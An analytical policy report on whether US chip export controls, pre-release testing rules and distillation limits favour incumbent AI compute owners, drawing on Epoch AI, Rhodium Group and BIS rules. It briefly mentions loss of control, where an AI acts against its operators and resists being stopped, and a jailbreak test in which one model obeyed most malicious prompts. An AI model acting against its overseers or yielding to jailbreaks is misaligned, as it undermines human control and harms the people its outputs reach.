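# Chip export controls, mandatory model testing and distillation limits: do AI safety measures protect the companies that already own the compute?

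## Who owns AI compute, and how a safety rule can favour them

Governments and AI companies have proposed many rules to reduce the dangers of the most capable AI systems, including controls on exporting advanced chips, compulsory testing of models before release, and limits on training one model on another's outputs. Critics say these three favour the companies that already have large amounts of computing power, some of which also campaign for the rules. Whether the critics are right depends partly on how each rule works and partly on who has the chips, how quickly new ones arrive, and other facts about the market.

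### Why compute matters

Compute is the computing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that companies use to train and run AI models. A model consists largely of numbers, known as parameters or weights, and training means repeatedly adjusting them to improve the model's outputs. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations in it, or FLOP. The highest known estimate is about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra of September 2026, according to Our World in Data, which charts figures from the research institute Epoch AI. An Nvidia H100, for some years the standard AI chip, can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second at its rated peak. At that rate, one chip would need about 30,000 years for the run, so developers use tens or hundreds of thousands of chips at once. Epoch AI estimates that one of the largest data centres of mid-2026, which Amazon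 built for the developer Anthropic, had the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and cost $35 billion.

More compute has so far produced more capable models in a fairly regular way, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. Dario Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* cites over a decade of evidence for it. Amodei heads Anthropic, a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains models at or near the highest capability of the day. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, goes further and argues that talent, data and better algorithms all matter, but that none of them helps a company with too little compute. More chips also allow more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, so on Anthropic's account an advantage in compute compounds.

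Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers whose supply of compute it wants the US government to restrict, and there is some reason to think its claim that compute is decisive is too strong. Chinese developers have a small fraction of American compute. Yet Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that in October 2026 the best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download), from the Chinese company Z.ai, was only six or seven months behind the best closed models in hacking skills. Anthropic says this is because Chinese companies have talented staff, find loopholes in the export rules, and copy American models by training on their outputs. If so, compute may be decisive for developing the most advanced models but much less so for following closely behind.

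In his proposal for regulation, Amodei names four dangers. The first is cyberattack, the only one already present, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview can find weaknesses in software and chain them together without human help. The second is that a model might help someone make a biological weapon. The third is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of the people running it and they cannot readily stop it. The fourth is automated AI research, in which models build better models. Amodei includes it because it could bring on the other three sooner.

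An export control requires a seller to get a government licence before sending listed goods or services to certain countries or customers. The United States applies such controls to advanced AI chips, mainly to keep them from Chinese companies.

Pre-release testing means checking whether a model has dangerous capabilities and adequate safeguards before the developer offers it to users. Amodei wants to require it for models above a compute threshold, with a qualified outside body running the tests and the government able to block a release.

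Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Limits on it range from clauses in a provider's terms of use to government action against companies that use fraudulent accounts to collect outputs on a large scale.

Testing addresses the four dangers directly. The case for export controls and distillation limits is more indirect, since a chip in Shanghai is no more dangerous in itself than a chip in Texas. Anthropic fears that the Chinese government would use leading models for repression and war, and that a close race would push companies on both sides to release models before checking them properly. In both arguments, the safety benefit comes from the American lead itself, which matters a good deal for the question of who gains.

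### Owners and renters

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The industry calls them hyperscalers because they run the largest fleets of data centres. Epoch AI bases its estimates on company accounts, analysts' figures and studies of individual data centres. It measures compute in "H100-equivalents", counting each chip by its peak speed relative to an H100. Google owns the most, with about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total, mostly in chips of its own design, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

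Few of the best-known AI developers are among the owners. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the hardware they use from cloud companies. The table shows estimates of chip use from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) alongside the main chip owners described in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Main owners of the chips |
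|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

The five central estimates add up to about 6.1 million, less than a third of the world total of roughly 20 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* takes its title from this finding. Much of the rest of the compute is used to rank advertisements and posts, answer searches, or serve the cloud companies' other customers.

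The phrase "companies that already own the compute" is imprecise, because Amazon and Oracle mainly rent their compute to AI developers and can rent it to a newcomer as readily as to OpenAI. A rule that kept newcomers out would protect the established developers more than their suppliers. Google is both a supplier and a developer. The developers that rent compute are strong because of their contracts and their ability to pay. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of that year alone, against $433 million in all of 2023. An incumbent is therefore any company with a large share of compute, revenue or users when a rule takes effect, whether or not it owns chips. A challenger is a company trying to enter the frontier market or catch up in it, at home or abroad.

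AI compute is even more concentrated by country. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI compute produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share was 78% for the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data. The news report adds that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but 10% by performance, because so many of its chips are less powerful.

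Epoch AI also found that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of world compute at the end of 2025, about half the 10% figure. The lower figure leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total compute, enough to close most of the gap. Neither figure includes chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, so both probably understate the compute Chinese developers can use.

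### Four ways a rule can favour incumbents

A rule entrenches an incumbent if it makes the incumbent's position harder to contest than it would have been without the rule. Suppose incumbents' market share falls from 70% to 60% over three years under a rule, but would have fallen to 50% without it. The rule has entrenched them, even though they lost market share. The hyperscalers' rise from 63% to 71% is not by itself evidence that any rule entrenched them, because they were spending heavily on data centres and might have gained as much without one.

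The effect of a rule is hard to estimate because nobody can observe the same market without it, as China's case shows. *Examining China's AI Financing*, a September 2026 study by the research firm Rhodium Group, puts the scale of China's AI buildout at 15 to 20% of American investment. Export controls do not account for the whole difference, since Chinese companies also have less money to spend. But their low spending is not independent of the controls, because a company that cannot buy the best chips has less reason to raise money for them.

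A rule can entrench incumbents by at least four routes, and it helps to keep them apart because the remedies differ.

A fixed testing cost weighs more heavily on small developers than on large ones. Suppose a testing rule costs every developer $10 million a year. That is 0.02% of OpenAI's compute budget for 2026, but 20% of the budget of a start-up with $50 million to spend on compute. A challenger training at the frontier needs billions of dollars for chips before it has anything to test, so another $10 million will hardly stop it. The cost does harm smaller companies working well behind the frontier if the rule covers them, but a size threshold (a cut-off in compute, revenue or spending below which the rule does not apply) can exempt them.

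**Restricted access to an input.** A company that cannot buy chips cannot make up for it by spending its budget well. Export controls deliberately put Chinese challengers in this position, but they also affect supply in the United States, because factories can make only so many advanced chips. IFP, an American think tank, argued in 2026 that the manufacturing capacity used for Chinese orders would almost certainly otherwise make chips for American customers. Its evidence was that the chipmaker TSMC and the main suppliers of high-bandwidth memory had far more orders than they could fill, with some customers offering double the usual price. By that reasoning, tighter controls leave more chips for American buyers. This can help American start-ups a little, but most of the freed supply would presumably go to the highest bidders, which are the hyperscalers and their largest tenants.

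**A distillation ban can make catching up more expensive.** If a developer spends $1 billion working out how to give a model some ability, a follower might get most of the way there for $50 million by distilling the result. An effective ban raises the follower's cost towards $1 billion but adds nothing to the leader's, because the leader has already paid. These figures are invented, but the same asymmetry exists whenever copying is cheaper than discovery. Some entrenchment may still be worth accepting, because leaders would have less reason to spend the $1 billion if followers could copy everything at once, and a follower's copy might lack the original's safeguards.

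**Delay and exemptions.** If every company must wait three months before each release, the gap between leader and follower stays about the same. The gap grows if only the follower has to wait, for example because the rule exempts models already on sale or because the regulator clears companies it knows more quickly. An exemption works like a delay for everyone else, since an approved company can keep buying or selling while its rivals apply for approval.

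Some of this is intended. Anthropic writes that action on chips and distillation could "lock in a 12-24 month lead" for the United States and its allies. Supporters of these measures are therefore asking for a market position that other countries would find harder to contest. The objection that the measures protect incumbents has more force inside the United States, where nobody defends a safety rule on the ground that it keeps American start-ups behind. It also has force if three or four companies end up holding a lead that was meant for a country.

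### How long a head start in chips lasts

Chips already installed give a company less of an advantage than they seem to, because the world's total compute is growing so fast. Epoch AI put growth since 2022 at about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, a company that bought no more chips would keep 30% of its original share after one year and 9% after two.

Growth has since slowed. Epoch AI now finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly 6-fold in 2023. That rate covers only new chips, but if additions keep growing steadily, recent chips soon make up most of the stock, and the whole stock grows at nearly the same rate. Epoch separately estimates that capacity grew 2.6-fold over the latest year. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, a company that stops buying chips keeps 40% of its share after one year and 16% after two. Google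 held a quarter of the world's compute at the end of 2025, so if it stopped buying, its share would fall to 10% after one year and 4% after two.

No hyperscaler is going to stop buying, of course. The more useful case is a company that receives a share n of all the new chips. After t years its share of the total is

s/gᵗ + n(1 − 1/gᵗ),

where the first term is what remains of the old position and the second is what the new chips have added. Compare two companies at g = 2.5. One owns 10% of the world's compute today and loses all access to new chips. The other owns nothing and gets 10% of every new batch. They draw level after about nine months, the time in which the total doubles. After a year the newcomer leads by 6% to 4%, and after two years by 8.4% to 1.6%.

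The calculation covers only chips. It overstates how much old chips matter, since they use more electricity for each operation and owners eventually retire them. But it also leaves out that a company that has chips today can earn revenue with them, run experiments and sign contracts for power and future supply, all of which help it get the next batch. If Anthropic is right that compute leads to better algorithms and that these gains compound, a head start may last longer than the hardware that produced it. Even that advantage, though, is largely a greater ability to get new chips. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, expects Anthropic and OpenAI to control most of the world's usable AI compute by 2028, the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reports in *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*. He reasons that the two will be taking half of all new capacity by the end of 2027, and that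 new chips do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation. The forecast is aggressive, but both companies own almost no chips today.

If compute keeps growing at its current rate, about 84% of the world's compute two years from now will be in chips not yet installed. Unequal access to those chips can therefore matter more than today's very unequal ownership. An export control can determine most of a country's share of compute in two years even if it leaves every existing chip in place. A testing rule takes no chips from anyone, so it can entrench incumbents only through its costs, delays or exemptions.

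## US chip export controls on China

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. It has revised the rules many times since, usually to tighten them, though in January 2026 it made some sales easier. In November 2026 it extended the controls to chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

### Which chips need a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the licensing system. It measures chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more generally needs a licence to be exported to China.

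The original rule also included a test of how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, responded by making versions of its best chips with slower connections for Chinese customers, and BIS dropped the test in October 2023. Chinese companies could also avoid the rule by taking delivery through a subsidiary in another country. Since November 2023, sellers have therefore needed a licence to supply any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips are going. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this requirement still applied, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

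A licence requirement amounts to a ban only if the government refuses the licences. BIS used to presume that it would deny applications for China, but since 15 January 2026 it has reviewed some of them case by case, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must have a TPP under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second, and must be shipped directly from the United States, according to the Compute Law Blog. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, with a TPP of about 16,000 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's newer B200 is well over both limits.

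To get an H200 licence, the seller must show that American customers have enough supply, and the computing power it exports may not exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The chips may not go to military users. The rule in the Federal Register requires an outside laboratory to test every shipment before it leaves the country. The buyer must also screen its own cloud customers, and the applicant must list any remote users in China and several other countries. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* reports that a 25% tariff also applies.

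### Rented chips

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import a Blackwell chip could still rent thousands of them in Malaysia. BIS had concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an analysis by the law firm Wiley. The chips stayed in place, and only the results of the computation crossed the border. Anthropic's *2028* paper cited a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their flagship models this way in South-East Asia, and asked the government to end the practice.

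An interim final rule, in effect since 19 November, closes much of this gap. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to BIS (2026). Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced chip needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use it to provide "significant" compute to companies from China, Macau or the other countries under a US arms embargo, more than 20 in all. The rule still does not treat renting as an export.

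Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s. A cluster of that size would take about 40 years to do a training run as large as GPT-6 Astra's. The threshold is therefore low enough to cover any serious attempt at a frontier model, but a small Chinese company can still rent a few hundred chips from a data centre with few other Chinese customers.

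Under the rule, data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a Chinese customer's training run among linked sites. An operator that bought chips to serve Japanese customers may also need a licence before switching them to a Chinese developer. Operators that already provided compute above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat should work on a company that plans to keep buying American chips, but it may work less well on one that has all the chips it wants. Morrison Foerster also calls the government's view of the legal status of earlier arrangements contestable.

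Two other parts of the rule matter for competition. Sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the commerce secretary sees a "higher-than-normal risk" that they will be diverted elsewhere (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Buyers with a US headquarters or parent company are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories, because a factory now has fewer ways to show that a customer's design falls outside the controls. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so the details could change.

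### The bills in Congress

BIS can loosen the controls it has tightened, as it did in January 2026. Members of both parties want to put some of the restrictions into law, and they have attached three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Chow (2026) reported the move in July in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, gave it in early December, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

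As of 9 December, the House's final version of the defence bill included the AI Overwatch Act, the Match Act and the Chip Security Act, and Congress was on track to pass it within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. At the current growth rate, the world's compute would nearly quadruple in 18 months. The Match Act concerns chipmaking equipment, including machines from the Dutch company ASML. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require exported chips to have a way to confirm their location.

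Introl reports that the House passed a fourth bill, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22. The bill was meant to close the rental route by statute, but the November rule has now done much of that.

### The safety argument

Supporters of the controls think a larger American lead leaves more room for caution. A developer that delays a model by three months for testing gives up half of a six-month lead, but only a sixth of an 18-month lead. Anthropic adds that governments in a close race may be unwilling to pass safety rules for fear of falling behind. It also calls for limits on the speed of AI development. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, Anthropic thinks the United States can risk slowing down only if China slows down too.

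Another argument for export controls is that they can limit how many developers are able to build a dangerous frontier model, because training one takes so much compute. Anthropic gives the example of its own Claude Mythos Preview. It says that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government would have had first use of its hacking abilities.

Anthropic also presents evidence that Chinese developers are less careful. As of 2025, only 3 of the 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek with a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards. The model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. The DeepSeek model was released in May 2025 and is old for this field, but Anthropic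 also cites an independent assessment from April 2026 that found similar weaknesses in Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

These figures are a reason to worry about Chinese models, but they are not evidence that a chip shortage makes their developers more careful. A company short of compute might well save some by testing less.

A larger problem with the argument about time is that export controls don't require American companies to use their lead to be more cautious. In Anthropic's preferred scenario for 2028, the American lead is 12 to 24 months and still growing. It would not usually grow if companies were giving up much of it to test more thoroughly. American companies also compete with one another, so a Chinese rival's troubles give OpenAI little freedom to wait if Google is a month behind it. Export controls can make caution less of a competitive disadvantage for American developers as a group,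 but turning the lead into safety would take something else, such as a testing requirement that binds all of them.

### How far behind the controls keep Chinese developers

Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that the best American models were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. Epoch AI's October figure of six or seven months for hacking skills is consistent with that. So after four years of controls, the gap is still a matter of months. Either the controls do little or, as Anthropic believes, Chinese companies have found ways round them. The November rule should provide a fairly good test of Anthropic's explanation, because it closes the main legal route to large amounts of advanced compute. If Chinese models are still six months behind at the end of 2027, and enforcement has been serious, that explanation will look much weaker.

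Early reports suggest that the rule could delay Chinese models. Moonshot, a Chinese start-up that usually releases a major model every six months, expects to take 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Its competitor Z.AI had hoped to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, by the end of 2026. One of the sources said the new restrictions could delay it to the first quarter of 2027 or later, although the model was already late, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation.

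If a company releases a model every six months, its newest model is three months old on average. With a 12-month interval, the average age is six months. If each new model were as close to the frontier on its release day as before, the longer interval would add roughly three months to the average gap, and six months just before a release. A gap of six or seven months would then grow to nine or ten on average, short of the 12 to 24 that Anthropic hopes for. The real effect could be larger, because a developer with fewer chips may also produce weaker models.

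It could also be smaller. The sources are anonymous and were describing their expectations. They spoke a week after the rule took effect, when existing data centres still had most of their 90 days left. Shortages also give developers a reason to economise. Z.AI released GLM-5.4 that week with 750 billion parameters, and says a new design lets the model match others about three or four times its size.

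### Whether controls help China build its own chips

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is the best-known opponent of tighter controls. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that the United States is best served when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology. He also said America should get the most advanced chips first and more of them than any other country. According to Rhodium Group, the reasoning behind this position is that tighter controls would speed up China's efforts to make its own chips and lose a chance to keep the country dependent on American ones.

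China's dependence on American chips could matter for safety as well as for sales. If China relied on those chips, the United States could threaten to withhold them should Beijing refuse to negotiate over AI. A China that had built its own chip industry under pressure from export controls would have less reason to negotiate. Anthropic, by contrast, thinks talks about safety go best when the United States has a large advantage. Both views are guesses about how Beijing would behave, and there is little evidence for either so far.

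Anthropic points out that China's big programmes to build up its chipmaking industry began years before the controls. It also cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans in which Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huawei's percentage could fall even if its output grew. For example, if Nvidia's output grew 2.5-fold in 2027, Huawei's could grow by a quarter and its percentage would still halve.

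The Huawei figures only partly answer Huang, because they reflect two kinds of control. Restrictions on chips increase demand for Huawei's products, while restrictions on chipmaking equipment, above all on the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, limit how many it can make. Huawei's low output is good evidence that the equipment controls work, but weak evidence of what would happen if the United States restricted only chips, which is where Huang's argument would be strongest. The defence bill's combination of the Match Act and the AI Overwatch Act therefore makes more sense than the chip ban would by itself.

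In December 2026, Rhodium Group estimated the effect of two possible US policies. Under a transactional policy, Chinese companies would rent American compute through the large US cloud companies. Under strict enforcement, the US government would block smuggling and remote access and withdraw the H200 licences. The table gives the compute installed in the United States as a multiple of all the compute available to Chinese firms.

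| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

If Huang is right, strict enforcement makes Chinese chipmaking grow quickly, while under the transactional policy it would have grown slowly. Even on this assumption, which is the most favourable to him, the American advantage in 2030 is five times under either policy, and in 2027 it is 12 times under strict enforcement and 7 times under the transactional policy. The estimates stop at 2030, though, and a Chinese industry that had grown quickly until then would presumably continue to.

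The choice of policy therefore depends largely on when the dangerous period comes. Rhodium Group traces the whole dispute to a disagreement about AI systems that build their own successors without human help. If such systems are close, and give the first to build them a decisive lead, an advantage in 2027 is worth far more than one in 2032. If AI continues to improve more gradually, the long-run disadvantages of a strong, independent Chinese chip industry matter more. Rhodium Group expects a muddled compromise between the two policies, partly because Washington fears Chinese retaliation.

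### Who gains in China

The controls reduce foreign competition in Chinese chipmakers' home market by a large amount, as a Chinese tariff would, except that here the US government is keeping its own companies out. The gain is uneven because Chinese chip designers that relied on factories abroad lose access to them under the November rule, while Huawei and others that manufacture at home may pick up their customers.

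The controls probably favour large Chinese AI developers over small ones. A company that stockpiled chips before the rules tightened can keep using them, although the stockpile soon matters less as the world's compute grows. The licence conditions for the H200 also suit large companies. Screening every cloud customer and supplying a list of remote users is ordinary work for a company the size of Alibaba, which rents out computing power and develops its own models. A start-up that cannot meet the conditions may have to rent computing power from a competitor.

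The November rule affects both groups, since Alibaba and ByteDance were also using data centres abroad. But those two companies have other sources of compute and money, while Moonshot's warning about its release schedule suggests how exposed a start-up can be. A measure aimed at China as a whole may well leave fewer Chinese companies near the frontier. That would entrench the companies that remain, even if it could also count as a safety success where the aim is to have fewer developers able to build dangerous models.

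### Who gains in the United States

American developers gain most directly, because the controls hold back their main foreign competitors. The Business Times reports that Chinese companies have developed competitive models at much lower cost, and that the new restrictions put this advantage at risk. Anthropic's paper openly includes commercial outcomes in its preferred scenario, where a small number of companies, all American, lead at the frontier and Chinese developers have no significant market share outside a few autocracies. Anthropic would expect to be one of the leading companies.

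Companies other than the incumbents also gain. Anthropic says that businesses have been slower to adopt Chinese open-weight models than the leading closed ones, so OpenAI and Anthropic may not be losing many large customers to Chinese models yet. An American start-up that sells cheap or open-weight models competes with Moonshot much more directly and could benefit more from Moonshot's delays. But a start-up that builds its product on a free Chinese model would lose.

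American challengers might also gain if chips that would have gone to Chinese users became available to them, and there is some evidence of this. The Business Times reported that Asian data centres were sounding out American clients to replace Chinese demand, and that the price of renting an Nvidia B300 had fallen from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. A start-up that rents 1,000 of these chips around the clock would save about $4.6 million a year out of $68 million. Incumbents with long-term fixed-price contracts would benefit less, at least at first. One month of prices is too little evidence to attribute the whole drop to the rule, since prices can fall for many reasons.

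The amount of compute involved also limits how much the price can fall. According to Rhodium Group's figures, the United States has six or seven times the compute available to Chinese firms. If every chip those firms use, including those made in China, went to American customers instead, the American stock would grow by about a sixth, which is two months of growth at the current rate. The extra chips would help companies that cannot get enough, but they would not change who can afford to train a frontier model.

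The proposed GAIN AI Act of 2025 would have given US buyers priority over customers in China and other restricted countries. The Business Times reports that Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against it, with support from the White House, and that Congress left it out of that year's defence bill. The conditions for H200 licences include a weaker form of this priority, requiring enough supply for American customers and tying exports to domestic sales. Neither version distinguishes between American buyers, so Microsoft gets the same priority as a start-up with ten employees but can place a far larger order. A rule meant to help challengers would have to reserve some chips for them.

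### What Nvidia's opposition means

Nvidia is as clear an incumbent as the AI industry has, and it has argued for looser controls for years. This is evidence against the view that the big companies simply arranged the controls for themselves. It is weaker evidence against the claim that the controls protect companies that use compute, because Nvidia mainly sells it. Nvidia does best when many companies can buy its chips. A large Chinese market would also make it less dependent on a few American customers, including Google and Amazon, which design their own chips.

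The incumbents disagree, roughly in line with their business interests. Anthropic wants strict controls on its Chinese rivals, while Nvidia wants to sell to them. The large cloud companies could gain either way, because strict controls hold back their Chinese competitors and Rhodium Group's transactional policy would send them Chinese customers. In the Senate hearing, Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of boosting Nvidia's profits at the expense of national security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Nvidia and Anthropic both have money at stake, and the numbers in Rhodium Group's table are a better guide to which of them is right than either company's motives.

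The least noticed losers may be cloud companies in Singapore, Malaysia and the other three countries on the new list. A Malaysian company building a data centre in Johor now needs an American licence for its advanced chips, even if it has no Chinese customers, while an American company building there does not. The exemption covers American buyers of any size, but those building large data centres abroad are mostly the hyperscalers, so in practice it gives the biggest owners of compute an advantage over local challengers that have not been accused of wrongdoing. The government has a reason for the exemption, since American companies are easier to supervise and punish. The 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, which the November rule formally repealed, applied similar reasoning to most of the world, capping chips for many countries and giving trusted operators a special status.

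## The 2025 AI Diffusion Rule and its trusted data-centre operators

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in its last week in office. The rule limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy, with higher limits for data-centre companies that the US government had approved. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but the Trump administration dropped the rule two days earlier, so nobody can measure how it would have affected the market. Its text is still worth studying because it set different limits for owners of compute depending on where they had their headquarters and how much compute they already owned.

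### Three groups of countries

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to send an advanced chip to any country, with exceptions. Companies based in the United States or 18 allied countries, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could generally buy chips for use in any of those countries without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain conditions. The existing near-ban on exports to China and other countries under a US arms embargo stayed in place.

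Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* counts about 120 countries in between, including India, Israel, Switzerland, Singapore and Malaysia. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were on the allied list, which left out Poland and Portugal.

Each country in the middle group had a cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. BIS would apply a presumption of approval to licences until a country reached its cap, then refuse them. A country that gave Washington satisfactory security assurances could have its cap doubled.

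Buyers could place small orders, up to 26.9 million TPP a year each, without a licence, and these chips did not count towards the country's cap. In *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the White House equated this limit to roughly 1,700 advanced chips and said that the overwhelming majority of orders were no larger, especially those from universities, medical institutions and research organisations. The law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed (2025) compared the whole arrangement to the Allies' rationing system in the First World War.

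### Two kinds of approved operator

A "validated end user" is a company that BIS has vetted in advance, so suppliers can ship to it without a new licence for each shipment. BIS opened this status to data centres in October 2024, and the Diffusion Rule split it into a universal and a national version.

Universal status was open only to companies headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 allies. A single approval let them build almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries. They could put no more than 25% of their AI compute outside the allied group, and no more than 7% in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of their compute in the United States.

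National status was open to companies from any country not under embargo, but each approval covered one country. It limited each company to a set amount of compute, which rose from about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to about 317,000 in 2027. BIS set these limits to keep national operators about a year behind the clusters it expected the most advanced models to need.

The security conditions were largely the same for both. An operator had to meet the US government's strictest standard for unclassified cloud services and have an outside assessor certify this every year. It needed a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response, and its server rooms could not have windows. It also had to vet its staff, report the chips at each site twice a year, and remove Chinese AI chips and advanced networking equipment from its supply chain.

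The application process was much less equal. BIS aimed to decide complete universal applications within 30 days and said it would add no conditions beyond the published ones. National applicants had no such target and could face extra conditions. They also had to submit a list of current and potential customers, and their government needed an arrangement with the United States, which a start-up could not negotiate itself.

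### Google and a start-up in Malaysia

Suppose Google had universal status and wanted to build a data centre in Malaysia, where a local start-up also wanted chips. The table converts the rule's limits into H100s at 16,000 TPP each and assumes that all of Google's 5 million H100-equivalents were powerful enough to count.

| Buyer in Malaysia | Limit (H100s) | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up using the small-order exemption | 1,700 a year | None |
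| All local buyers with ordinary licences, together | 50,000 for 2025–2027 | A licence for each sale |
| Local company with national status | 99,000 at the end of 2025 | Approval for Malaysia |
| Google with universal status | 350,000 at the end of 2025 | One approval for most of the world |

Google could have had about 200 times as many chips in Malaysia as the start-up could buy in a year without a licence, and seven times the cap for the whole country. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, Morrison Foerster likewise expected the 7% limit to amount to hundreds of thousands of chips.

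With 1,700 H100s running at their rated peak, the start-up would have needed almost two years to do 10^26 FLOP of training, the threshold at which the rule began to control a closed model's weights. Renting more chips from Google would not have helped, because without BIS's permission an approved operator could not train a controlled model for a company from outside the allied group, or for anybody at a site outside it. The start-up could have built products on rented chips or trained smaller models, but it had no easy way to become a frontier developer.

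National status would have helped the start-up a lot by raising its limit to more than a quarter of Google's. But if Google's stock of chips grew 2.5-fold a year, in line with the world's, 7% of it would be about 2.2 million H100s by the end of 2027. The national limit stopped at 317,000, so Google's limit would have grown from 3.5 times the start-up's to 7 times.

The percentage limits also made universal status worth less to small American companies. Seven per cent of a fleet of 20,000 H100s is 1,400, fewer than any buyer could get through the small-order exemption. A small American company could still apply for ordinary licences abroad, which BIS promised to review with a presumption of approval. Its size would have added delay and paperwork more than it restricted access. The Malaysian start-up had a harder problem, since it could not qualify for universal status at any size.

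Of the measures so far, the AI Diffusion Rule comes closest to protecting companies that own the compute. Chip owners had to apply for approved status, and their limits depended on what they owned. OpenAI, which rents its compute, would have had to fit its overseas plans within the allowances of Microsoft, Oracle and its other suppliers.

### Who objected

Oracle was one of the five American hyperscalers and could have applied for universal status, but it attacked the rule before BIS published it. Oracle's *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (2025) said the rule would shrink the global chip market for American firms by 80% and hand it to the Chinese. That figure is hard to believe as an estimate of sales, because most AI compute ends up in the United States, where the rule set no cap, and the capped countries could still buy chips.

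Oracle's reason for objecting is easier to understand. The rule would have favoured it over a Malaysian competitor, but would also have limited how much it could build in Malaysia. Oracle could still have lost overall if the smaller market outweighed the protection from competitors.

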